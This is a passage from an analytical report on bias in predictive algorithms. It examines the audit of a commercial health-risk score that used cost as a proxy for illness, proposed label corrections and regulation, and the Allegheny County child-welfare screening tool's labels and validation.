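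The result also differs between versions. Mullainathan's undated slides, *Two Stories of Race and Algorithms*, describe the same kind of simulation, with the share of Black patients rising from 17.7 to 36.1 per cent and a gap of 28 per cent in chronic illnesses at the cut-off. The share at least doubles in both versions, so the direction of the result is more certain than its exact size.

The figure also does not describe people who joined the programme. NIHCM's *Can We Improve Racial Equity When Targeting Care Management Programs?*, a summary by the foundation that funded the study, refers to patients "automatically enrolled". But only 1.3 per cent of the sample enrolled, while 3 per cent scored above the 97th percentile and were identified automatically. More than half of those identified must therefore not have enrolled.

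### The manufacturer repeats the analysis

After finishing the audit, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. This total covers the whole dataset, so it is not comparable with the gap of one condition per person at the hospital's 97th percentile. The manufacturer's result is still strong evidence, because the company had no obvious interest in confirming a fault in its own product.

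In a statement quoted by Healthcare Finance News, Optum thanked the researchers for "their validation that the cost model was highly predictive of cost" but called their conclusions misleading. It said that the score was only one of many pieces of information that health systems should use to select patients, the most important being the doctor's expertise. The model did predict cost well, but that does not make cost a good measure of need. Optum's second point is about how people use the score, which can be tested against the hospital's enrolment records.

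### What doctors did with the scores

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients who enrolled with those whom four simulated rules would have chosen. Each rule filled the same number of places. Two of the rules also kept the actual enrolment rate within each percentile of the score, changing only which patients with similar scores got in.

| Who enrols | Black share of those enrolled | Share of all active chronic conditions |
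| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual enrolment | 19.2 per cent | 3.3 per cent |
| Random choice among patients with similar scores | 18.3 per cent | 3.4 per cent |
| Worst predicted health among patients with similar scores | 26.9 per cent | 6.4 per cent |
| Highest predicted cost overall | 17.2 per cent | 4.7 per cent |
| Worst predicted health overall | 29.2 per cent | 7.6 per cent |

Random choice shows what would have happened if doctors had added nothing to the score. The Black share of actual enrolment was 0.9 percentage points higher. Choosing the sickest patients within each band of scores would have raised the Black share by 8.6 points, so the doctors achieved about a tenth of the possible correction. The paper gives the 0.9-point difference a P value of 0.83, which would make it indistinguishable from chance, but the standard errors for the actual and random shares, 0.3 points each, suggest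 a real difference. Either way, the doctors' expertise did not remove the bias at this hospital.

The enrolled patients also accounted for no more of the sample's chronic conditions than randomly chosen patients would have. This does not prove that the doctors chose badly, because they may have looked for patients who were willing to take part or whose problems a nurse could help with. Enrolment also depended on which practice patients attended, whether they lived in a nursing home and whether they had continuous insurance. The simulations ignore most of these practical obstacles.

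Because the doctors worked with the algorithm, their choices do not show whom they would have enrolled without it. Rayid Ghani, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Nature that auditors should always compare an algorithm with human decisions before concluding that it makes things worse. In unpublished work on public health, criminal justice and education, his team had made that comparison and found the algorithms biased, but less so than the people. The audit establishes that the score favoured white patients over equally sick Black patients, but not whether the hospital would have been fairer without it.

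### One hospital, recorded illness and assumed benefit

The manufacturer's replication largely resolves the concern that one hospital might be unusual. In *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, Singh and Natesan Ramamurthy (2019) found the same kind of bias in care management models they trained on spending data from a nationally representative American survey. Neither the replication nor the survey study covers what doctors did with the scores, so the evidence on enrolment still comes from a single hospital with its own cut-offs.

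The audit also provides little evidence about people without insurance. Everyone in the sample had commercial insurance or Medicare, so there was no separate group for Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. The gap between need and spending may well be larger among people with worse access to care, but these data cannot show whether it is.

A harder problem is that the measure of health has some of the same weaknesses as cost. A chronic condition enters the records only if a doctor diagnoses it, and doctors may miss more illness in people with poor access to care, as in the earlier diabetes example. For diabetes, Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, prefer a label that also includes a blood test. Missed diagnoses probably led the audit to understate the gap in health between Black and white patients. Black patients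 made fewer outpatient visits, 4.31 a year compared with 4.94, despite being sicker. If doctors missed more of their illnesses as a result, the true gap was larger than one condition.

The laboratory results do not depend on a diagnosis, but they exist only for patients whose doctors ordered a test. If doctors tested Black patients only when they seemed very ill, the Black patients with results would be sicker on average than Black patients in general. Blood pressure data are less likely to have this problem because clinics measure blood pressure routinely, and Black patients also had worse readings at the same score.

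The programme could have distorted the comparison by changing the health of the people who joined it. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks and ruled out a large effect on their health measures. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* reanalyses the artificial records and suggests that enrolment changes how well cost tracks illness. It divides patients into high and low groups by cost and by illness. Among the sicker patients, 39 per cent of those outside the programme had low costs, compared with 13 per cent of those inside it. Among the less sick patients, 37 per cent of those outside and 64 per cent of those inside had high costs.

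Closer supervision could produce this pattern by generating more appointments and bills. But only 452 of the 48,784 records were for enrolled patients, and the hospital had not enrolled them at random, so they may have differed in other ways. The audit found no difference in the programme's effects by race, so enrolment is unlikely to explain the racial gap.

The audit cannot show whether the sickest patients gain the most from care management. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that health systems assume this, and counting chronic conditions relies on the same assumption. The count also gives every condition equal weight, although a nurse may be able to do much more about uncontrolled diabetes than about some other illnesses.

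Total cost is a doubtful guide to who would benefit from the programme, even if its only aim is to save money. Such programmes work mainly by preventing sudden crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. The blood tests also identify patients, such as those with severe diabetes, for whom better management could prevent catastrophic complications. Many of the Black patients below the cut-off would therefore plausibly have gained from the programme, but nobody measured how much.

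### Checks that this model would have passed

A developer who tested the algorithm on cases held back from training would have compared predicted costs with actual costs and found that it performed well. This comparison was also the industry's standard test. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated ten of the most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost.

An auditor who compared costs by race would have found the model fair by that standard, because Black and white patients with the same score cost nearly the same. The auditor would not have found race among the inputs either. Counting the patients selected could have given false reassurance, because the count would not have shown how much sicker the Black patients were. They made up 17.7 per cent of patients above the 97th percentile and only 11.9 per cent of the sample.

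Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) argue in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* that bias from a mismeasured proxy is harder to detect than other kinds of algorithmic bias. In this case, the data needed to detect it were available. The researchers exposed the problem by comparing the health of Black and white patients with the same score, and the manufacturer was able to repeat the comparison on its own national records after they showed it their results. Cost was a convenient proxy. Obermeyer told Scientific American that it summarizes a person's health needs efficiently, appears in many datasets and requires no cleaning.

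## Whether a health model with a poor label can be repaired

If a model trained to predict cost understates illness, the obvious repair is to train it to predict illness instead. Obermeyer and colleagues tried this at the hospital they audited, which had records of both cost and illness. Developers without a better label have to correct for the errors in the one they have, and all the methods for doing so rely on assumptions about those errors. Even a perfect measure of illness would not show whether the sickest patients benefit most from a care management programme.

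### Three labels for the same patients

Obermeyer and colleagues built three new models in the same way from the same patients' records, leaving out race as the manufacturer had. The first predicted total cost in the coming year, the second predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. They fitted each model to a random two-thirds of the records and tested it on the rest. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3 per cent.

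| Label | Share of everyone's total costs | Share of everyone's avoidable costs | Share of everyone's active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 16.5 per cent | 18.7 per cent | 10.5 per cent | 14.1 per cent |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2 per cent | 21.5 per cent | 13.0 per cent | 21.0 per cent |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1 per cent | 18.2 per cent | 14.8 per cent | 26.7 per cent |

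The models differed only in their label, so the label explains why the Black share nearly doubled. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the models' performance as "notably similar", which is fair for avoidable costs. Patients chosen for their predicted illness accounted for 18.2 per cent of these costs, barely less than the 18.7 per cent for patients chosen by total cost. The difference is larger for total cost, where the share falls by about a quarter, from 16.5 to 12.1 per cent. That would matter to an insurer interested only in total cost. A programme that works by preventing emergencies would lose very little by choosing patients for predicted illness, and those patients would have about 40 per cent more chronic conditions than patients chosen by total cost.

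A label in dollars can be less biased than total cost, as the avoidable-cost model shows. Black patients in the sample averaged 0.35 emergency visits a year, compared with 0.19 for white patients, although Black patients saw doctors in outpatient clinics less often. Emergency spending therefore reflects some of the illness that total spending misses.

The model trained on illness still fell well short of the 46.5 per cent in the audit's swapping simulation. That simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have, whereas a real model has to select patients a year earlier using their insurance claims. A hospital that switched to a health label should therefore expect a result closer to 26.7 per cent.

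### The manufacturer's combined label

After the manufacturer confirmed the bias on its national data, the researchers suggested keeping the same patients, predictors and training process but having the model predict an index that combined health and cost, instead of future cost alone. The change required little new engineering and cut Black patients' excess of chronic conditions at the same scores from 48,772 to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent.

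Some bias remains because cost is still part of the label. In the earlier example, spending per illness was $2,000 in group A and $1,500 in group B. Suppose the index is the average of a person's number of illnesses and their cost divided by $1,750, the overall cost per illness. Someone in A with 6 illnesses gets (6 + 6.86) ÷ 2 = 6.43, and someone in B with 7 gets (7 + 6) ÷ 2 = 6.5. The sicker person now ranks higher, but would rank lower on cost alone. However, someone in A with 7 illnesses gets 7.5 and outranks someone in B with 8, who gets 7.43. Giving illness more weight would correct this case too, but would make the cost predictions less accurate.

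The test behind the 84 per cent figure also favours the index, because it counts chronic conditions and the health part of the index probably measured much the same thing. A more independent test would take Black and white patients with the same new score and compare them on something outside the index, such as blood pressure.

*A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) works out when such a second measure is informative. Suppose that illness affects blood pressure, and that race is related to blood pressure only through illness. If Black and white patients with the same score then have different blood pressure, their illness must differ too. Equal blood pressure would suggest equal illness only if blood pressure were also a sensitive measure of illness, because a noisy measure can look the same in both groups even when illness differs.

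Recorded diagnoses do not fully meet the first condition, since access to a doctor affects who gets diagnosed. Mhasawade and colleagues also warn against improving a model's fairness as measured against the faulty label. For instance, a developer who fitted separate cost models for Black and white patients might predict each group's bills more accurately but rank patients by illness less fairly.

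It is unclear whether the combined label ever reached hospitals. In 2019 the researchers were working unpaid with the manufacturer and hoped to include the improvements in a future version. More than four years later, Obermeyer (2024) wrote to the Senate Finance Committee, in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, that "many of the biased algorithms we studied remain in use today". That statement covers a family of public and private algorithms, so it does not show what happened to this one. At the hearing, according to KFF Health News' *The Health 202*, Obermeyer said it was unclear whether the commercial algorithm was still on the market.

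### Leaving out misleading inputs

A developer who has only cost data can still change the inputs. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give a formula for when an extra input does harm. Let f(X) be the prediction from the existing inputs and f(X, Z) the prediction after adding another input, Z, with both models fitted to the label. In simplified notation, adding Z changes the average squared error on the intended outcome by

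V − 2C

V is the variance of f(X, Z) among people with the same X, and C is the covariance between f(X, Z) and the intended outcome among those people. The extra input makes predictions worse whenever V is greater than 2C. The researchers' practical rule is to drop an input that is unrelated to the intended outcome or shifts predictions in the wrong direction, which covers the cases where C is zero or negative. But an input that contains some real information can also make predictions worse, if C is positive but less than half of V.

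Suppose a group of patients have the same diagnoses, and half of them had high medical bills last year. Next year those patients will cost $12,000 each and the others $8,000, but the care they actually need would cost $10,500 and $9,500. A model without past bills predicts $10,000 for everyone and is wrong about need by $500 for each patient. A model with past bills predicts costs perfectly and is wrong about need by $1,500 for each patient. V is 2,000², or 4 million, and 2C is 2 × 2,000 × 500, or 2 million. Past bills do help predict need here, but the model predicts a difference of $4,000 between the two halves when the difference in need is only $1,000. In this example, adding past bills would help only if the difference in need were more than half the difference in cost.

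On the audit's artificial records, a cost model found more of the patients who would be seriously ill when it did not use past spending and demographics. This repair is encouraging because it requires no new labels or change of method. However, the 22 variables that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues removed included race, which the commercial algorithm never used. The comparison therefore does not show how much the manufacturer's algorithm would have improved by dropping past spending alone.

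The researchers could also check the result only because the records included each patient's illnesses in the following year. A developer with such records could train on illness directly, while one without them can calculate V but has to make an assumption about C. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the intended outcome for a small sample of people, which may be too small to train a model but large enough to show which inputs to leave out.

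### Building the error into the model

Mikhaeil and colleagues keep the troublesome input and use it to correct the label. They tested this method on diabetes, using data from a national health survey in which people report whether they have been diagnosed and have their blood sugar measured. They trained the model with only the diagnoses as labels, then used the blood tests to check its predictions.

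The correction relies on published estimates that doctors had failed to diagnose 29 per cent of diabetics without health insurance and 16 per cent of those with it. Mikhaeil and colleagues assume that diabetes can be placed on a scale of severity. In their model, people have the disease once they pass one point on the scale but are diagnosed only at a higher point, which is higher still for the uninsured. The researchers set these points to reproduce the published rates of missed disease.

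In effect, the odds of a diagnosis are about 0.81 times the odds of having diabetes for insured people and 0.68 times for uninsured people. If an insured person and an uninsured person each have a 14 per cent risk of diabetes, their odds of having it are 0.14 ÷ 0.86 = 0.163. The insured person's odds of a diagnosis are then 0.132, a probability of about 12 per cent, and the uninsured person's are 0.111, or about 10 per cent. The model reverses this calculation, so it converts the insured person's 12 per cent chance of diagnosis and the uninsured person's 10 per cent chance into the same 14 per cent risk of diabetes.

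Ordinary models trained on the diagnoses underestimated everyone's risk, and adding insurance status made this worse for the uninsured. The corrected model's predictions closely matched those of a model trained on the blood tests. The correction raised the share of people classified correctly only from 85.8 to 86.2 per cent, but this is a poor measure of the improvement, because if 14 per cent of people have diabetes, a model that classified everyone as healthy would be right 86 per cent of the time. A clinic deciding whom to test needs accurate risk estimates, and these improved for both insured and uninsured people.

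The method works this well only if the assumed error rates are right. The published rates covered the same country and almost the same years as the survey, so they matched it about as well as outside information can. The model also assumes that doctors never diagnose diabetes in healthy people and that, apart from small individual differences, only insurance affects how severe the disease must be before doctors notice it.

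Mikhaeil and colleagues also applied their approach to a simulation of crime and arrests taken from Zanger-Tishler and colleagues. The approach did better than the models that included neighbourhood and those that left it out, but the researchers had centred its assumptions on the true values. When they supplied a wrong value for the link between neighbourhood and crime, the prediction errors again varied with neighbourhood. They recommend a sensitivity analysis when the error rates are uncertain.

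To correct the health algorithm in this way, the manufacturer would have to estimate how much less hospitals spend on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. It would then need each patient's race, which it had deliberately left out of the algorithm. Mikhaeil and colleagues acknowledge that using this information may conflict with laws against treating people differently by race, and that their method cannot resolve the conflict.

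### Predicting outcomes with and without the programme

Enrolling in a care management programme can change both a patient's health and how it is recorded. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* therefore proposes separate predictions of what happens if the patient enrols and if they don't. To predict outcomes without the programme, the developer uses only data from patients who did not enrol and makes two corrections.

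The developer makes two corrections to the data on unenrolled patients. One reweights these patients so that they resemble the whole population. If half of all patients stayed out of the programme but only a fifth of those with heart failure did, each unenrolled patient with heart failure counts 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5 times. The other correction adjusts for errors in the label, using the false-positive and false-negative rates for unenrolled patients. The developer then repeats the procedure for patients who enrolled.

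If nobody knows the error rates, developers can estimate them using what the paper calls *anchor assumptions*. Suppose that, without the programme, the chance of a recorded illness ranges from 5 per cent for the lowest-risk kind of patient to 70 per cent for the highest-risk kind. If the lowest-risk patients are certain to be healthy, the 5 per cent must be false positives. If the highest-risk patients are certain to be ill, the records must miss 30 per cent of cases. A patient with a recorded risk of 44 per cent then has a true risk of (0.44 − 0.05) ÷ 0.65 = 60 per cent. Developers can also replace one of these assumptions with a reliable outside estimate of how common the illness is.

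The researchers tested the method on synthetic data, in which they knew every person's outcome with and without the intervention. The table gives the percentage of people for whom each model, trained on 60,000 records, correctly predicted the outcome without the intervention. A model trained on the true outcomes scored about 77%.

| False positives and false negatives in the label | Allows for the decision but not for label errors | Corrects both, with estimated error rates | Corrects both, with known error rates |
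| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 40 per cent | 51.4 | 69.1 | 73.7 |
| 20 and 20 per cent | 75.1 | 66.6 | 72.5 |
| 40 and 0 per cent | 61.9 | 64.6 | 75.0 |

The correction helps a great deal when most of the errors are in one direction, but it does harm when false positives and false negatives are equally common. In that case, a true risk above 50 per cent still produces a recorded risk above 50 per cent, so yes-or-no predictions needed no correction and the extra calculations only added uncertainty. Having to estimate the error rates, rather than knowing them, also worsened the results by between 4 and 10 points, even though the anchor assumptions held exactly in these data.

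The method requires that the label's error rates do not vary with patients' features and that every kind of patient had some chance of receiving each decision. It also requires that the data include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. The audited hospital fits this last requirement poorly, because doctors could consider information about patients that was not in the records. Very few patients enrolled, so predictions of outcomes under enrolment would also be imprecise.

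For a more realistic test, the researchers used randomized trials, including a lottery in Oregon that offered people public health insurance. They chose it partly because a lottery rules out hidden reasons for who got the offer. They deliberately introduced errors into the records of 12,994 people. When they knew the error rates, they could estimate the average effect of the offer about as well as they could with a model trained on the correct records. This is good evidence that the arithmetic works on real patients' data, though the errors were artificial.

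### Patients who need help and patients whom a programme helps

A patient's expected benefit is the difference between their predicted risk without the programme and their predicted risk with it. Choosing patients by predicted illness can replace this calculation only if those with the greatest needs also benefit most. Obermeyer and colleagues cite earlier evaluations that support care management and say that many people consider it effective, but the best-known randomized trial of a programme for very ill patients gives reason for doubt.

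Amy Finkelstein and colleagues studied a programme in Camden, New Jersey, for people with complex medical and social problems who had repeatedly been in hospital (*Health Care Hotspotting*, 2020). Nurses, social workers and community health workers visited patients after they went home, coordinated their appointments and helped them apply for social services. The researchers randomly assigned 800 patients to the programme or to usual care. Within 180 days, 62.3 per cent of the programme group and 61.7 per cent of the control group were readmitted.

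Admissions among the programme's patients fell by 38 percentage points in the months after enrolment, but they fell by a similar amount in the control group. The programme recruited people at an especially bad time in their lives, and many would have needed less hospital care afterwards anyway. A health system that judges its own programme only by whether high-risk patients improve can easily mistake this decline for a great success.

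The trial shows that great need does not guarantee a large benefit. Care management may still help at the audited hospital, where most patients had commercial insurance and the typical candidate was probably less ill than the trial's patients. Readmission is also only one outcome, and the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a reduction of about 6 percentage points to an increase of about 8. Some patients may have benefited even if the average did not change.

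Finding those patients would take a much larger trial. If researchers split the 800 patients in half, for example into those with and without diabetes, and estimated the programme's effect in each half, the margin of error would rise from about 7 points for the whole trial to about 10 for each half and 14 for the difference between them. The trial could detect a difference only if the programme worked far better for one half than the other. A model that ranks individual patients by benefit makes many such comparisons at once.

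Avoidable cost is a reasonable compromise in the meantime, since it at least concerns the emergencies that care management is meant to prevent. But "avoidable" here means only that the money was spent on emergency visits and hospital stays, and nobody had shown that the programme would have prevented them.

Ranking patients by benefit could also bring back some of the unfairness that a health label removes. Patients who struggle to get to a clinic may gain less from extra appointments, and the same difficulty kept their past costs low. A benefit model would correctly rank them lower, although they might have benefited as much as anyone from transport or home visits. The model estimates the benefit of the current programme, so a health system should consider changing the programme before it turns such patients away.

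### What regulators asked for

New York's financial services superintendent, Linda Lacewell, and its health commissioner, Howard Zucker, wrote to UnitedHealth Group on 25 October 2019, the day *Science* published the audit. According to Government Technology, they told the company to prove that Impact Pro did not "rely on racial biases or perpetuate racially disparate impacts", or stop using it. They considered the results unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not", FOX 5 New York reported in *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. The reference to impacts mattered because the algorithm did not use race. However, the company's answer would depend on whether it compared patients' costs or their illnesses.

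In February 2024, Senator Ron Wyden complained that the Department of Health and Human Services did not really oversee how health systems and insurers used such tools, according to the transcript in the Senate Finance Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* (2026). He was promoting a bill that would require health systems to regularly check their tools for harmful bias.

In written evidence for the same hearing, Obermeyer proposed that public programmes such as Medicare use their buying power instead. Developers would have to state exactly what their algorithm predicts, so that a cost model could not be sold as a measure of "health needs". The algorithm's accuracy would then be tested on independent data, overall and for protected groups. Developers would not have to reveal how the algorithm works. Obermeyer co-founded a company that offers such tests, so he has an interest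 in this idea, though the service is free to developers.

The proposal directly addresses the fault in the health algorithm, whose buyers may not have realized that "risk" meant cost. It would not remove the fault by itself, because a model honestly described as a predictor of cost could pass the test and a hospital could still use it to decide who needs help. Buyers would also have to ask for evidence that the stated label suits the decision.

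In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule on patient care decision support tools under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. From May 2025, hospitals, insurers and other covered organizations would have to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them.

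The rule's duty depends on a tool's inputs, but the bias in the health algorithm came from its label. The duty would have covered that algorithm because it used age and sex. It would not cover a cost model that used only diagnoses and past bills, although the rule's general ban on discrimination still would. A hospital could therefore check every tool on its list and still miss one that ranks patients by how much care they have managed to get.

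## Studies of child-welfare records

Obermeyer and colleagues could test a cost model against patients' illnesses because hospitals record both costs and illnesses. Nobody keeps a comparable record of harm to children. An agency learns of harm only if someone reports it and an investigator confirms it, so most studies of the AFST rely on records that the child-welfare system produced. A few also use hospital data, which capture only some kinds of harm.

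### How the county makes and shows the score

When someone reports a concern about a child, Pennsylvania's staff first classify the report. The county must investigate every report of abuse as state law defines it, whatever the AFST score. It can choose whether to investigate the others, which mostly allege neglect, and the AFST is meant to inform that choice. These discretionary reports made up about three quarters of the 15,768 the county received in 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019).

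The call screener enters the names of everyone connected with the report, and the software looks up their records in the county's data warehouse. The county has revised the model several times. The first two versions differed as follows:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Introduced | August 2016 | Late 2018 |
| Labels | Placement within two years if the county investigates; a new report within two years if it does not | Placement within two years |
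| Records | Child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, behavioural health, public benefits | Child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, behavioural health, births |
| Type of allegation | Not used | Used |
| Score shown | Highest of both scores for any child | Highest placement score for any child, or a risk category |

For version 2, the builders used 45,801 records of children whose reports Allegheny County had investigated between 2010 and 2014. They fitted a LASSO regression, which penalizes large weights and sets many of them to zero. It kept 126 of the 451 candidate variables. More complicated methods performed about equally well, but the county preferred a simple set of weights, partly because it is easier to run and maintain.

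The variables include earlier reports about the child, the months a parent spent in the county jail, and whether the mother smoked before the pregnancy. The county dropped public-benefit records because the data had changed since the builders developed version 1, not because critics had objected to them. Version 2 still used other signs of poverty, such as the neighbourhood's poverty rate and whether Medicaid had paid for the child's birth.

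The model scores each child separately, but the screener sees only the highest score in the household, so a large family is more likely to show a high score. About 15 of every 100 children score 18 or more. If the scores of three siblings were unrelated, the chance that at least one scored that high would be 1 − 0.85³ = 39 per cent. Siblings share much of their family history, so their scores are similar and the real effect is smaller. In the county's test data, 23.8 per cent of reports met version 2's definition of high risk.

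The Allegheny County Department of Human Services described the current rules in a research summary in April 2024. If the highest score is 18 or more and at least one child is under 16, the screener sees the words "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software selects an investigation by default. If the highest score is 12 or less and every child is at least 7, the default is not to investigate. Supervisors can override both defaults, including for the highest scores, which the county used to call "mandatory screen-ins". Investigators and caseworkers never see the score.

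The county still uses the AFST in 2026. According to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), the latest model is version 3, in use since July 2019. It still predicts removal from home within two years. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build the tool and continue to work with the county. Other researchers number the versions differently, so "version 3" does not always refer to the same model.

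### Why the county dropped one of its labels

Suppose that under version 1 an older child scored 12 for placement in foster care and 15 for a new report, while a younger sibling scored 7 and 11. The screener would see a score of 15, with no indication that it was for a new report rather than for placement.

Allegheny County gave several reasons for removing the new-report label. The label was only loosely connected to serious abuse and neglect, since, for example, a custody dispute can produce many calls about the same issue. Reporting is also the stage at which Black children are most overrepresented, so a model that predicts new reports tends to reproduce that disparity. Screeners increasingly doubted that reports that scored high on this label needed investigation. When the builders compared the scores with hospital records of injuries, the new-report scores added no information about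 injuries beyond the placement scores. Chouldechova and colleagues add that Pennsylvania widened the group of people who must report suspected abuse at the end of 2014, so the model had learned from reporting patterns that no longer held.

These are good reasons for keeping only placement, which is closer to the intended outcome of serious harm. But the discarded label, new reports, was more independent of the agency. Reports come from teachers, doctors, relatives and neighbours, whom the county does not control, while placement happens only after the agency has acted.

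### What a placement records

According to Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023), the designers also wanted screeners to consider the risk of future harm instead of whether a report meets the current definition of maltreatment. A record of foster care placement measures future harm only indirectly. For a child to enter foster care, someone must report the family, the county must investigate, and a judge must order the removal. Each step depends on people's decisions as well as on the danger to the child.

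The Allegheny County Department of Human Services has answered the objection that the AFST merely predicts what the child-welfare system will do. It considers placement "reasonably independent" of the agency because a judge decides on it and parents, children and the county all have lawyers. A court hearing protects against some mistaken removals, but the agency's investigation largely determines which cases reach a judge, and a hearing cannot correct for those that don't. The tool's builders accept in their report on version 2 that there are "valid concerns" that such models predict the system's response rather than the underlying risk.

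This is a particular concern if the system responds differently to Black and white families. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite a Michigan study by Jason Baron and colleagues, who found that calls about Black children were 55 per cent more likely to lead to foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. If the same ratio held in Allegheny County, and 10 of every 100 white children at a given level of danger entered care, then 15.5 of every 100 Black children in equal danger would enter care. As in the re-arrest example, a model that predicted placements perfectly would reproduce this difference and pass every test against the records.

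The size of any such difference in Allegheny County is uncertain. Baron and colleagues measured future maltreatment by whether there was a new investigation within six months, which is also a record made by the child-welfare system. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite national research in which racial differences in confirmed abuse resembled those in infant mortality and low birth weight. This suggests that some of the gap in placements reflects real differences in risk, and poverty is a likely cause of those differences.

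In the county's own check of version 2, Black children with high scores entered foster care slightly more often than other children with high scores, and the builders concluded that non-Black children's scores were slightly too high by comparison. That conclusion is correct if the aim is to predict placement. But if agencies and courts remove Black children more readily than other children in equal danger, the same scores could be fair as estimates of danger, or even too high for Black children.

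Selective labels are also a problem, because the builders could use only the 56 per cent of the 82,211 records in the county's version 2 dataset that concerned investigated reports. Version 2 added the type of allegation, which gives the model some of the information that influenced screeners' past decisions, but not the details of what the caller described.

Interventions also make the label a less accurate measure of danger. If an investigation kept a child safely at home, the record shows "no placement", the same as for a child who was never in danger.

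*The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 audit of the tool by the American Civil Liberties Union, raises the further concern that the score affects the outcomes used to judge it. Investigators do not see the score, so it cannot influence them directly, but a high score still makes an investigation more likely, and a child can enter care only after an investigation. The outcomes used to build version 2 avoid this problem because they end in July 2016, the month before the county introduced the tool, but outcomes from later years are subject to it.

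The measurement problem also affects Allegheny County's case for introducing the AFST. The county reported that screeners had dismissed 27 per cent of the cases the model rated highest-risk and sent 48 per cent of those it rated lowest-risk for investigation. These figures show that screeners often disagreed with the model, but each disagreement was a mistake only if the model was right about the child.

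### The oracle test

Chouldechova and colleagues use the oracle test to separate complaints about a model's statistical performance from complaints about something else. If the county had an oracle that predicted placement perfectly, some concerns about the AFST would disappear and others would remain:

| Concern | Would a perfect oracle remove it? |
| --- | --- |
| More than half of high-risk reports lead to no placement | Yes |
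| The model predicts placement less accurately for Black children | Yes |
| One child's mistaken score puts a whole family in the high-risk category | Yes |
| The county does not know what would have happened to children it did not investigate | Yes, if the oracle also knows what would have happened |
| A court may remove a child who was not in danger | No |
| Some harm never comes to light | No |
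| An investigation may not help the child | No |

Much of the technical work on the AFST concerns problems that a perfect predictor would solve. The builders measure accuracy by the chance that a randomly chosen child who later entered care has a higher score than a randomly chosen child who did not, so 50 per cent is no better than a coin toss. They first reported 77 to 78 per cent for version 1, but this was too high because siblings, who often enter care together, appeared in both the training data and the test data. The county now gives 70 per cent for version 1. Version 2 achieved 76 per cent overall, 74 per cent for Black children and 77 per cent for others. Even at 100 per cent, the model would still predict mistaken removals along with justified ones.

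The test sorts concerns but does not show how serious they are, and some belong in both groups. A racial gap in scores, for example, could come partly from errors in predicting placement and partly from unfair placements. The test also needs a clear statement of what the oracle predicts. An oracle that predicts placement after an investigation would give a low score to a child whom a visit would save, even though that child might be seriously harmed without one.

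### Injuries as an outside check

The builders compared the score with hospital records to learn whether it reflects danger as well as the agency's behaviour. They linked the county's data to records from UPMC Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which most children in the county use. Vaithianathan and colleagues published a study of this kind in *JAMA Pediatrics* in August 2020. The county's 2019 report on version 2 gives detailed results for children who visited the hospital after being reported to the agency.

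The results are odds ratios, which compare children in the high-risk category with all other reported children. If 10 of every 100 other children later visit the hospital with an injury, an odds ratio of 1.73 means that about 16 of every 100 high-risk children do.

| Reason for the hospital visit | All children | Black children | Non-Black children |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
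| Abusive injury | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

High-risk children were more likely to visit the hospital for every kind of injury measured. This is good evidence against the claim that the score predicts only the agency's own behaviour, because the agency does not decide which children are injured. An earlier comparison for version 1 found a much larger contrast between the ends of the scale. Among children with a score of 20, 0.65 per cent had a hospital visit for self-inflicted injury or suicide, compared with 0.03 per cent of those with a score of 1. Such visits were still rare among children with the top score.

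The builders also looked at deaths and near-deaths serious enough for the state to require a review, counting only those more than 50 days after the report. Each extra point on the version 2 score was associated with 0.074 more of these events per 1,000 children, or about 1.4 more per 1,000 at the top of the scale than at the bottom. The association was statistically significant, but these events are so rare that the score could not identify which child would die.

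The table includes cancer as a placebo test. Maltreatment does not cause cancer, so a strong link between scores and cancer would suggest that high-risk children visit this hospital more often for some other reason. The county concluded from the weak overall link that the AFST was identifying children at risk of "abuse-related injuries only". For non-Black children, however, the odds ratio for cancer was statistically significant and slightly higher than that for abusive injury. Perhaps high-risk families relied more on this hospital or had poorer health. Some of the link between scores and injuries among these children may therefore have nothing to do with maltreatment.

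The links with injury were also weaker for Black children. This could be because placement indicates danger less reliably for them, but differences in hospital use could produce the same pattern. Each odds ratio compares high-risk children with others of the same group, so it cannot show whether Black and non-Black children with equal scores suffer equal harm. Testing that would require comparing injury rates between the groups at each score, as Obermeyer and colleagues did for chronic conditions.

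Injuries are also a limited measure of the harm that screeners have to judge. Rittenhouse and colleagues list the allegations in the reports that the county could choose whether to investigate, and a report can contain several:

| Allegation | Share of discretionary reports |
| --- | --- |
| Inadequate physical care | 29.4 per cent |
| Caregiver's substance abuse | 21.5 per cent |
| No home or an inadequate one | 10.8 per cent |
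| Physical maltreatment | 9.1 per cent |
| Sexual abuse or exploitation | 2.0 per cent |

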